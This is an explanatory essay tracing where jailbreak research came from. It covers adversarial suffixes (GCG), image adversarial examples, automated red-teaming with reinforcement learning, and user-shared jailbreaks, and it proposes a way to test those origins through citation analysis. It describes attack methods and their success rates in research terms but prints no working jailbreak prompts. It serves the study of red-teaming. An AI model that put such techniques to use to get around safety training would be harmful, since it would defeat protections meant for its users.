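# What jailbreak papers cite: language-model attacks, adversarial examples and red-teaming

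## What are the rival accounts of where jailbreak research came from?

A language model such as ChatGPT learns to write by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. Its developers then train it to be useful in conversation and to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Users have shared jailbreaks online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a research literature quickly followed. Its papers explain why jailbreaks work and automate the search for new ones, and many propose defences.

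Researchers disagree about where the methods in these papers came from. One of the most influential papers, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), shows why the question is awkward. It presents Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that automatically searches for adversarial suffixes, which are strings an attacker adds to a request so that the model complies. GCG produced suffixes that were universal, meaning that one string worked across many requests. Suffixes tuned on open models also transferred to commercial models whose internal workings the team could not see. When the team tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful test requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of the requests, but Anthropic's Claude 2 complied with only 2.1%.

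The paper opens with the effort to "align" language models, which here means training them not to produce harmful content. It then describes research on attacking machine-learning models as "a largely separate line of work". The rest of the paper joins the two. Slightly earlier, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had said in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that they were unifying the same two research directions. If the two were separate until 2023, attack methods must have reached safety-trained language models by some route, and there are at least four published accounts of that route.

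### The attack on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built so that a trained model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the attack as an optimisation problem. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the change d that solves

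maximise L(f(x + d), y), with the size of d at most e.

Here x is the picture as a list of pixel values, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The loss L is a number that rises as the classifier's answer moves away from y. Training changes the classifier to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the classifier fixed and changes the picture to raise it. The limit e commonly caps how much any single pixel can change, and when e is small the picture looks the same to a person.

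An example is a classifier for pictures of three pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and answers "cat" when the score is above zero. A picture of a cat with pixels 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier gets it right. If e is 0.1, the attacker darkens the two pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and brightens the one with a negative weight by 0.1, which gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The score becomes 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.3, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−score)), L rises from 0.55 to 0.85. No other change within the limit raises L more.

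The score fell by 0.6, which is e times the summed sizes of the weights (2 + 3 + 1), so the damage grows with the number of pixels. A picture of 30,000 pixels with the same average weight would lose the same 0.6 if every pixel moved by 0.00001. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that this kind of arithmetic is the main reason neural networks are so easy to fool. Their attack raised a simple linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network's score isn't a simple weighted sum, so for deep networks they used the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and moved every pixel by e in whichever direction raised the loss. Mądry and colleagues preferred to take many smaller steps, bringing the picture back within the limit whenever it went outside.

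Very little of this applies to text without changes. An attacker can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 but has to replace a token whole, and gradient search over tokens needed its own methods. The limit e also loses its purpose, which is to keep the right answer fixed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack on an image classifier, because the right answer changes too. A harmful reply is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreak can be any text.

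Whether a jailbreak is an adversarial example therefore depends on the definition. Goodfellow and colleagues required a small change to an ordinary input, which rules out a page of elaborate role-play. Carlini and colleagues required only that an adversary design the input to cause incorrect behaviour, which covers such role-play. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) distinguishes jailbreaks from adversarial examples. It defines a jailbreak as a modified prompt that draws an on-topic answer to a request the model should refuse. In its account, a jailbreak brings out an unsafe capability rather than causing a mistake, can work whatever the request, and is usually readable by a person. The second of these differences is the weakest because, as Zou and colleagues note, researchers had found universal perturbations for images by 2017.

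### Four accounts

People who worked on image classifiers trace jailbreak research to their own field's move to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, write that when their field turned to language models, researchers "approached the problem as if it were a (vision) adversarial example problem". Rando and colleagues describe a field that began with spam filters and images and then shifted to language models. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) similarly describes researchers transferring their knowledge of adversarial attacks to the new area.

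These accounts are first-hand, but they are less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Nicholas Carlini is an author of the Nasr paper, the Rando paper and both of the 2023 papers that are presented as joining separate fields. Nasr and colleagues argue that the image approach worked poorly on language models. Automatic attacks that needed little computation had beaten any human at fooling image classifiers, whereas expert humans routinely outdid the automatic attacks on language models. Carlini and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. The better of two existing text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot with safety training, while altered pictures easily fooled models that accepted pictures as well as text. So jailbreak research may have borrowed from image research and still have taken from it rather little of what makes jailbreaks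 work.

Another account traces jailbreak research to red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. People can do this search, or another model can, which is called automated red-teaming. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the alignment field, credits two groups that published in 2022, one led by Ethan Perez and the other by Deep Ganguli, with bringing the idea into AI "and more specifically, alignment". *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) extends this history to later attacks. It describes early red-teaming as a search for particular harmful inputs, and says later work, including GCG, developed more structured attacks that consistently got past safety measures.

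Some papers appear in both histories. Nasr and colleagues list Perez's 2022 paper among the attempts to repeat the success of gradient attacks on images, while Ji and colleagues list it among the works that carried red-teaming into alignment. GCG is also described as a descendant of image attacks in one place and of red-teaming in another. Each claim is a sentence or two of background in a paper about something else, and none of these writers shows where each part of a method came from.

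Another account traces jailbreak research to natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. A 2026 survey by Zhou, Sun and Meng, *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, begins with programs that search for prompts. It names AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA, which showed that a computer could optimise a piece of text to steer a model's output. This account leaves out the work on images. The strongest support for it comes from Zou and colleagues, who describe GCG as "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt method". They also suggest why nobody had made the extension work before. Earlier text attacks mostly aimed to fool text classifiers, and the attacker had to preserve the meaning of the text because misclassifying gibberish is not an interesting failure. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer from a model doesn't have that constraint and can use gibberish.

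Zhou and colleagues oversimplify the chronology a little, however. They place all three programs before the widespread study of jailbreaks, but PEZ dates from 2023, and by then users had been trading jailbreaks for weeks. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 user accounts, and the team sorted them into 131 families, which it calls communities. Most of the accounts posted a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

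A fourth account is that chatbot users invented jailbreaking and researchers studied it afterwards. Wei and colleagues say that many early attacks were "discovered and shared in a decentralized manner". Ji and colleagues credit alignment researchers with red-teaming, but concede that most jailbreaks were scattered across the internet in informal reports. Users also influenced the automatic attacks. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, an aim that Zou and colleagues trace in part to the manual jailbreaking community.

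Security practitioners also belong in this account, although the case for them rests mostly on the term "red-teaming". *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces red-teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet adversary and a blue team defended. It then follows the practice through computer security and airport security to AI. Nobody seems to dispute the etymology, but *STAR* (2024) treats red-teaming as an umbrella term for any method that adversarially probes a system, and AI companies can adopt a term that broad without adopting any of the military's techniques.

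Security writers' accounts of their relations with AI researchers support the same conclusion. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of red-teaming in computer security, but it also cites a systematic review which found the two communities working mostly independently, with separate researchers and conferences. Its thesis is best read as advice about what the two should become. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that when ChatGPT came out, few people in AI knew about red-teaming unless they had a background in the military or in security. The evidence that jailbreak research came from ordinary users is much stronger, because it includes actual attacks with dates.

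The four accounts don't have to conflict over every attack, since a role-play prompt from Reddit and a machine-made suffix could easily have different origins. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. It takes two categories from Wei and colleagues: attacks that set a model's helpfulness against its training to refuse, and attacks that use kinds of input the safety training never covered. It adds a category for failures of adversarial robustness, a term from the image literature, and another for mixtures. The accounts conflict over the automated attacks, especially GCG, where three of them have a published claim and the fourth has at least a partial one.

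### Who counts as the alignment community

Testing the red-teaming account requires a way to tell alignment researchers from everybody else. A workable rule is to define the alignment community as the researchers and organisations who say they want to make advanced AI systems act as intended. This community overlaps with academic machine learning, and the word "alignment" does not help to separate them. Zou and colleagues use it in what they call a narrow sense, to mean keeping a model from generating harmful content. When Carlini and colleagues mention "some alignment researchers", they mean people such as Stuart Russell and Joe Carlsmith, who want advanced systems aligned to avert an existential risk to humanity. Ji and colleagues define alignment more broadly and make robustness one of its four objectives. Under that definition, much of the research on fooling image classifiers counts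 as alignment research, and the first two accounts are no longer distinct.

The Center for AI Safety is hard to place. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) recounts that the non-profit's 2023 statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and this aim plainly puts it in the alignment community. The GCG paper lists the center as an affiliation for two of its six authors, and the center supplied computing for many of the experiments. Yet the other affiliations are Carnegie Mellon University, Google DeepMind and a Bosch research centre, and American military research agencies provided some of the funding. Two of the authors, Carlini and Zico Kolter, had also already published on the robustness of classifiers.

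Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning group at the University of California, Berkeley, also has ties to both academic machine learning and alignment research. Steinhardt co-wrote a 2021 paper, *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, on whether language models can predict people's ethical judgements. *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, took its main set of 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work, so its materials as well as its authors connect it to alignment research.

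Safety teams inside the AI companies are even harder to place, because they hire from both traditions and use ideas from both. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is about keeping very advanced AI safe, a central alignment topic. Its basic defence against jailbreaks is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that fool the model and then train the model on them, and it says the same defence is used for adversarial examples in other domains. A researcher's employer doesn't show which tradition they belong to either. Carlini listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation in 2023 and Anthropic in 2025, and Milad Nasr moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI over the same period, but both kept writing about how to break the defences of machine-learning models.

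## How can a reference list show where a method came from?

Scientists conventionally cite the work they build on, so the reference lists of jailbreak papers are evidence of where the methods came from. But researchers also cite the models they attacked, the rival methods they compared with their own, and works that are customary to mention. A fair test therefore involves counting the references and then checking the text to see how each one was used.

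### Choosing the papers

Whoever runs the test should fix the list of papers before counting anything, because it would be easy to keep adding papers until a favourite account won. A paper qualifies if later authors in its family built on it or compared their results with it. There are five families:

- Red-teaming: the 2022 papers led by Ethan Perez and Deep Ganguli.
- Adversarial suffixes: the 2023 papers by Zou and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues.
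- Text attacks behind suffix search: AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, with the works their authors built on.
- Jailbreaks in ordinary language: the papers by Wei and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, and the best-known programs that write readable jailbreaks.
- Defences and benchmarks: the early defences against GCG, and the standard sets of requests on which researchers compare attacks.

Such a list can't represent the whole field. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, count nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. They took the papers for their own study from four reading lists on the code-sharing site GitHub, and even that selection held 246 jailbreak papers besides the benchmarks. The list isn't a random sample either. Chu and colleagues found that researchers cite a safety benchmark more when its authors are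 prominent and when its code runs without repairs, but not when the code is better written. If attack papers are similar, a list of influential ones over-represents well-known researchers, some of whom made their names in image robustness. The test can therefore show where the methods that others copied came from, but not how a typical jailbreak paper came about.

### Sorting the references

The coder, meaning whoever reads and labels the references, puts each cited work into one of seven categories.

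| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Image-domain robustness | Attacks on image classifiers and defences against them, including general papers whose main tests were on images |
| Text attacks and prompt search | Programs that search for words or tokens that make a language model or text classifier fail, or that steer its output |
| Alignment training and theory | Ways of training models to follow human preferences or to refuse requests; arguments about the risks of advanced AI |
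| Alignment-community red-teaming | Deliberate searches for harmful behaviour by people or organisations in the alignment community |
| Dialogue safety and software-style testing | Research on offensive or unsafe chatbots; checks on language systems that imitate the testing of software |
| Informal and security sources | Forum posts, social media and blogs; research on computer security |
| Everything else | Models, datasets, general machine learning, and whatever fits nowhere above |

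The coder categorises each cited work by its subject, usually regardless of who wrote it, so Carlini's papers on images and on text go in different rows. Alignment-community red-teaming has to be an exception, since that category depends on who did the work. For it, the coder uses the aims that the authors or their organisation had stated when the work appeared. Other red-teaming counts as dialogue safety and testing, unless it comes from computer security.

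The coder classifies a general paper on robustness by the domain of its main experiments. If those are split evenly between images and text, the coder calculates the shares both ways and reports the range. An attack that uses an altered picture to fool a chatbot counts as image-domain work because the altered input is a picture. A company's technical report on a new model belongs under "everything else", even if the company is Anthropic and the report has a chapter on red-teaming.

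Citations to other jailbreak papers are hard to classify because the papers are contemporaries, so a citation gives little evidence of where a method came from. The coder groups token-search attacks with text attacks, and red-teaming by alignment groups with other red-teaming. The coder puts the remaining jailbreak papers under "everything else" and also counts them separately so that readers can exclude them.

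### Share, placement and function

The simplest measure is a category's share of the reference list, n/N, where n is the number of works in the category and N is the number in the whole list. The coder should give both n and N, because in a list of 20 one reference changes the share by five percentage points.

Placement is the part of a paper where the authors cite a work: the introduction, method, experiments, related work or appendix. Authors are more likely to have used a work they cite in the method section than one they cite in the related work section, which surveys similar research. But they often cite the same work in several places.

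Citation function is what the citation does in the text. Six codes are enough for jailbreak papers:

- Background: the work gives context, and nothing in the method depends on it.
- Target: the work describes the model or the safety training that the attack is supposed to defeat.
- Contrast: the authors say how their approach differs.
- Baseline: the authors run the older method and compare results.
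- Material: the authors take data, test requests or a model from it.
- Component: the authors build part of their method from it.

To record a component, the coder needs a passage in the citing paper acknowledging that it was borrowed, and should then check the cited work for it. A cited work can have more than one function.

A field can supply a paper's method yet account for only a small share of its references. Here is the reference list of an invented paper that presents a new way to search for adversarial suffixes.

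| References | Category | Placement | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Alignment training and theory | Introduction | Target: the safety training that the suffixes defeat |
| 5 | Alignment training and theory | Introduction | Background: an argument that advanced AI is dangerous |
| 6 | Alignment-community red-teaming | Experiments | Material: a set of harmful requests |
| 7 | Text attacks and prompt search | Method | Component: the search over tokens |
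| 8 | Image-domain robustness | Method | Component: tuning one perturbation on many inputs |
| 9–10 | Everything else | Experiments | Material: the models under attack |

The two alignment categories together have 6/10 of the references, while text attacks and image robustness have 1/10 each. But both components of the attack came from outside alignment research, so these shares don't show where the method came from.

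Every jailbreak paper has a reason to cite alignment work, because a jailbreak needs safety training to defeat. Such a citation supports the red-teaming account only if it credits alignment researchers with part of the attack. Borrowed material is an intermediate case. Wei and colleagues took harmful requests from red-teaming work, but used them to test their attacks rather than to design them.

### Why authors cite

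Researchers have studied citing since the 1960s, and much of what they found is discouraging for anyone who wants to count references. In 1975 Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified 706 references from 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics. They judged 41% of the references perfunctory, meaning that the article didn't need them, and 14% negative, according to Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis*, a review of research on why authors cite. In the same year, Chubin and Moitra used their own scheme on 43 physics articles and found only 20% inessential and 5% negative. The different schemes may explain part of the gap. *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (Murugesan and Moravcsik, 1978) also found that citing habits differ between specialties and between parts of the world, so it would be unwise to apply either study's percentages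 to machine learning.

Surveys of authors give similar results. Nicolaisen describes one by Cano in which engineers called 26% of their own references inessential. In another, by Terrence Brooks, 26 researchers at the University of Iowa explained why they had included about 900 references. Around 70% had more than one motive, persuasion was the most common, and giving credit was the least important. A later critic noted that the researchers probably took "persuasion" to mean building a case, which makes the result less troubling than it sounds. Some authors may not have read what they cite. Simkin and Roychowdhury found in 2003 that almost 80% of the misprints they studied in references were repeats, which suggests that authors copy references from one another's lists.

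Researchers can also make the opposite error and fail to cite work that influenced them. For *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), the biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 randomly selected papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew, and reconstructed what each bibliography should have contained. They estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover the influences visible in them. The papers had 216, or 30%, and coverage in individual papers ranged from 0% to 64%. In *Problems of citation analysis* (1989), MacRoberts and MacRoberts reviewed the field's difficulties and concluded that researchers had neglected most of them, and that ignoring them leads to major error. The 30% figure depends heavily on their judgement of what had influenced each paper, which nobody can check by observing influence directly. Traag (2025) describes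 a similar problem in research evaluation, where the quality of research is unobservable.

Defenders of citation counts mostly concede that individual reference lists are incomplete. Henry Small replied in 1987 that the issue was whether references indicate influence statistically, over many papers. Nederhof and Van Raan agreed that relying on one paper would give a seriously mistaken picture of a field, but argued that valid patterns appear in a large enough sample. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, called incomplete citing a truism in *Validation of Citation Analysis* (1997). He thought the proper question was whether a paper cites most of the relevant work that led up to it. In a fast-moving field, that work may be only a few years old.

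In a 2003 study of four fields, Moed and Garfield found that papers with shorter reference lists cited proportionally fewer authoritative works. This is also some evidence against the view that authors cite mainly to impress, since authors doing so should have cut those works last when short of space.

In *Validation of Citation Analysis*, MacRoberts (1997) thought the only remaining disagreement was over Garfield's belief that biased citing is random, which MacRoberts rejected. The difference matters a great deal for jailbreaks. Suppose a typical jailbreak paper has 20 influences, ten from published research and ten from internet forums, and cites six of them. If the six are picked at random, the reference lists of many papers will together be about half research and half forums, which is correct. If every paper cites five pieces of research and one forum post, forums will make up a sixth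 of the references, however many papers are counted.

The evidence favours MacRoberts on this point. In *Problems of citation analysis*, a study of biogeography articles that shares its main title with the 1989 review, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) found that authors cited some types of influential work and left out others. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,746 papers from three leading 2025 conferences on natural language processing. About 7% to 11% of the authors' citations were to themselves or past co-authors, and the rate was highest for citations that supported the authors' own claims. When language models supplied citations for the same gaps in the text, the figure stayed below 1.6%. Liu and colleagues note that close colleagues may be the relevant experts. Even so, a researcher from image robustness will tend to cite that field more than an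 outsider who drew on the same work would.

The statistical defence doesn't help a test that uses a short list of papers, and a long list wouldn't remove this kind of bias. So a passage in which authors credit a component is good evidence, but a missing citation is weak evidence. Garfield advised historians to start with the earlier literature and chart what grew out of it, because nobody would learn how influential Einstein was from the references of 1997. For jailbreaks, that means also reading the earlier papers that GCG built on, since authors stop citing early work once they can cite its successors.

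### Can a language model do the coding?

Labelling each citation's function by hand is slow, and computer scientists have tried to automate it for about 20 years. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open language models on two standard collections of citations. SciCite has three classes (background, method, and comparison of results), and ACL-ARC has six (background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, and future work). Scores are F1 out of 100, a measure that combines how often a label is right with how many of the true cases the model finds. With instructions and examples alone, the best model reached about 80 on SciCite and 62 on ACL-ARC. After further training on labelled citations, it reached 87 and 68. The finer distinctions were harder, and neither scheme has a class for works cited as targets.

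Those models were small and are now old. Liu and colleagues used newer ones to label citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning. Three people labelled 90 of the same sentences. Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human majority on 73% of them and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 60%. The corresponding values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement, were 0.60 and 0.39. Kappa is

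(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With three equally common labels, two coders who guess will agree a third of the time. Corrected for chance, 73% agreement becomes (0.73 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.60. Both models are fast, cheap versions, and stronger ones would probably do better.

The kind of mistake matters more here than the rate. When the two models disagreed, 92% of the disagreements were over whether a citation was a mere mention. Liu and colleagues could tolerate this because their main findings concern support and contrast. But it would make a test of origins unreliable, because that test depends on the same distinction, between work cited as background and work that supplied a component of the method.

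One of their examples comes from QAVA, a 2025 paper on adversarial attacks against models that accept both pictures and text. QAVA states that early attacks concentrated on images and that later studies extended them to text, and it cites three text attacks. Gemini labelled the citation a mention, which is reasonable. But the sentence also briefly states the image account, so a coder who treated it as evidence of descent would be counting that claim without testing it.

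Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, try to measure how much each cited work contributed to a paper. Ideally, they argue, one would compare the paper with versions written without particular references, but those versions don't exist. So they ask a language model to divide the paper's credit among its sections, then among the paragraphs of each section, then among the passages that discuss cited work. Suppose the method section gets 0.4 of the credit, one of its paragraphs gets half of that, and a passage citing two works gets a quarter of the paragraph's share. The passage is then worth 0.05, and each work gets 0.025. Their tests on 50 papers that people had annotated showed that the number of times a paper cites a work is a poor guide to how much the work contributed. A weakness of their approach for tracing where a method came from is that it splits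 credit equally within a passage, even if one work supplied the algorithm and the other contributed little.

For a short list of papers, people can do all the labelling themselves and use a language model to catch what they missed. Two coders should work separately, report how often they agreed and settle differences by rereading the text. They shouldn't rely on kappa alone, because it can be misleadingly low when one label is very common, as "background" usually is. Chu and colleagues had two people rate the installation guides that came with benchmark code. Both answered "yes" for 22 guides, leaving only two borderline cases. Kappa was still only 0.47, while Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided labels, was 0.90.

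### Versions of a paper

Most jailbreak papers appear first as preprints, which authors post online before peer review and can revise at any time. A conference version may follow. Authors add references between versions, sometimes because a reviewer wanted them or a rival has published. They also move sections into an appendix to meet a page limit. The share and placement of citations can therefore change while the method stays the same, and two careful coders can get different counts if they use different versions of a paper.

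Every count should therefore name the version it came from. The earliest version is the best evidence of what the authors were thinking of when they invented the method, and a work first cited in a revision may have been added as a courtesy or a belated acknowledgement. If a conclusion depends on such a work, the coder should check the first version.

Software that compares references can mistake two versions of a work for different works. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), the language model used as a judge treated the identifiers of a preprint and its published version as a mismatch, while a human annotator recognized them as the same work. The coder should merge such pairs before calculating N. Databases also lack records for some references. Liu and colleagues could match only 86.7% of the human authors' citations to a record in a large index of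 publications, and they dropped the rest. Such an index is unlikely to include Reddit threads, so an automatic count is especially likely to miss informal sources.

Language models may also have written parts of the lists from 2025 onwards. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people chose, and wrote fewer contrasting citations. An author who lets a model draft the related work section will probably cite famous papers whether or not they mattered to the method. This is another reason to give more weight to the lists from 2022 and 2023.

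### What each account predicts

If jailbreak research grew out of attacks on image classifiers, the suffix papers should credit image research for working parts of their method, such as the optimisation setup, the tuning of one perturbation on many inputs, or the procedure for testing transfer. Citing many image papers in the related work section would not be enough. The account fails for any attack whose paper cites image research only as background, unless the parts came from image research indirectly, through older text attacks.

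That exception matters for the natural language processing account, which predicts that the components came from text attacks. GCG fits this prediction at the first step, since Zou and colleagues call it an extension of AutoPrompt. But the account holds only if AutoPrompt and its predecessors also took their search from language research. If those papers credit image research for the search, it reached GCG through natural language processing but did not begin there.

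The red-teaming account holds only if later authors took attack methods from the 2022 papers, such as using one language model to write attacks on another. It fails if they cite alignment work almost entirely as a target, or only as a source of harmful requests for testing. It would also be doubtful if the 2022 authors had taken their methods from dialogue safety or software testing, because alignment researchers would then have passed the methods on without originating them.

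If jailbreak research began with chatbot users, researchers who study jailbreaks in ordinary language should have taken prompts or strategies from forums and social media. This account is wrong if they trace the strategies to earlier research, or if the research came first. Authors tend to leave forum posts out of their reference lists, so the coder should also read footnotes, acknowledgements and dataset descriptions, and shouldn't treat a low share of references to forums and social media as a refutation. A low share would count more heavily against the security version of the account, because security researchers publish papers that anybody can cite. If that version is right, attack papers should take components from the security literature, and sharing the term "red-teaming" doesn't count.

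An account of where jailbreak methods came from can be right for role-play attacks but wrong for suffix attacks, so each family should be judged separately. When a method has components from more than one category, the coder credits all of them and then identifies the one the attack depends on most.

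## What did the red-teaming papers of 2022 cite?

The red-teaming account relies mainly on three papers that appeared in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one language model to write questions that would provoke another. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic paid people to provoke the models. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hired contractors to fool a classifier and then trained the classifier on the examples that had fooled it.

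Only Redwood's reference list gives much space to research on image classifiers.

| Paper and version | All references | Image-domain robustness | Programs that attack text models | Tests of language systems by people or templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, February 2022 | 93 | 5–7 | 10 | 14 |
| Ganguli and colleagues, November 2022 | 61 | 1–2 | 1 | 13 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, November 2022 | 55 | 8–11 | 2 | 8 |

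Image robustness makes up 5% to 8% of DeepMind's references, 2% to 3% of Anthropic's and 15% to 20% of Redwood's. The image column gives ranges because some works cover both images and text, and others study image-model failures for purposes other than attack or defence. The last column includes tests that people wrote with a model's help, but leaves out general research on toxic language. The Anthropic and Redwood counts come from revised versions, so they may include references missing from the first versions.

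### One language model questions another

Perez and colleagues wanted to find a chatbot's harmful replies before its users did. The chatbot was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). A hand-written passage at the start of each chat made it behave like a conversational assistant. In the attack, a "red" language model, also Gopher, writes a question, the chatbot replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is offensive.

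The team tried four ways of getting questions out of the red model:

- Zero-shot generation: the red model continues the opening of a list of questions, with no examples to imitate.
- Few-shot generation: the red model also sees a few of the zero-shot questions, which a program picks at random but with a preference for those that drew offensive replies.
- Supervised learning: the team trains the red model further on the zero-shot questions that worked.
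- Reinforcement learning: the red model writes questions, gets a larger reward the more offensive the classifier finds the reply, and changes so as to earn more.

The trouble with reinforcement learning is that the red model can find one question that works and ask nothing else. To discourage this, the team penalised the model for drifting away from its starting point. In simplified notation, the red model maximises

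average reward − b × D, where D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)).

The sum runs over every possible next token w. The starting model gives that token probability q(w), the retrained model gives it p(w), and b sets how heavily drifting is penalized. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the retrained model moves to 0.6 and 0.4, D is only about 0.02. If it moves to 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.37. The penalty is therefore very small when the model's habits change a little, but much larger when it fixates on one token.

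The 500,000 zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The rate was 7.7% with few-shot generation and 8.7% with supervised learning. With reinforcement learning, it was 13.9% under the strongest of three penalties and 42.3% under the weakest. The questions also became repetitive under the weakest penalty, with 78% containing the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible so often drew an offensive reply.

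Questions written by paid human adversaries drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time. The red model exceeded that rate only with reinforcement learning, and under the strongest penalty its questions were about as effective and as varied as the human ones. It also found different things, since 37 of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies didn't appear in the human data.

These attacks weren't strictly jailbreaks, because nobody had trained this version of Gopher to refuse. Perez and colleagues also used the classifier to determine which attacks succeeded, and they warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased. They recommend using the method in addition to human testing.

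### What the image papers were for

Five works on the DeepMind list clearly belong to image robustness. A paper by Christian Szegedy and others drew attention to adversarial examples in neural networks, and one by Goodfellow and colleagues explained them. The other three, one by Yanpei Liu and others and two by Nicolas Papernot and others, are about transfer between models.

Perez and colleagues cite Szegedy to contrast their approach with research on adversarial examples, which, they write, usually finds inputs that look arbitrary or unintelligible. They wanted well-formed questions, because a real user might ask one and because a pattern among the failures can show developers what to fix. The unintelligible inputs they had in mind came from gradient searches over text, so the contrast applied to text attacks as well as image attacks. GCG produced strings of this kind a year later.

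The other citations of image research are in the closing discussion. The team cites Szegedy, Liu and Papernot to warn that outsiders could develop an attack on one model and use it on another. It cites Goodfellow when suggesting, as future work, that a company's own red team could use gradients, which outsiders usually can't see. The team's method needed no gradients from the chatbot or the classifier, and the team says it deliberately avoided assuming access to them.

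Under the codes set out earlier, these citations are contrast and background, and none is a component. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Nasr and colleagues that the paper was an attempt to repeat the success of gradient attacks on images. DeepMind's attack is automatic, as the image attacks are, but that alone is weak evidence that it was derived from them.

Perez and colleagues took their components from elsewhere, most visibly from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset made at Facebook. They trained their offensiveness classifier on it, and that classifier supplied the reward in reinforcement learning and chose which questions the few-shot method imitated. The dataset also provided the human questions they used for comparison, the sample conversations for an experiment with longer dialogues, and the 20 offensive questions they turned into templates to test whether the chatbot insulted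 some groups more than others. They had tried classifiers that ignored the earlier part of a conversation, including Google's Perspective API, and found them inaccurate.

The team credits the KL penalty to four works: two led by Natasha Jaques, one of them on dialogue; one led by Simon Schmitt on reinforcement learning in general; and a 2019 paper on training language models from human preferences. Only the 2019 paper is clearly alignment research. Its first author, Daniel Ziegler, later led the Redwood project, and another author, Geoffrey Irving, supervised the work at DeepMind. The few-shot method drew on OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, which showed that a large language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

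In 2020 Haochen Liu and others had already used reinforcement learning to find prompts that led a dialogue model to produce undesirable responses. Perez and colleagues cite that work among the earlier attacks from which they distinguish their own. They added a large pretrained language model as the attacker, which made the questions fluent and let the team steer them towards a chosen topic by rewording the prompt.

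### From fooling a filter to goading a chatbot

The dialogue research behind the dataset began with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew in less than a day, after users had provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages. Perez and colleagues open their paper with a quotation from Microsoft's explanation. Facebook researchers Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had already cited the episode in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, in which they tried to make an offensive-message filter that people couldn't easily get around.

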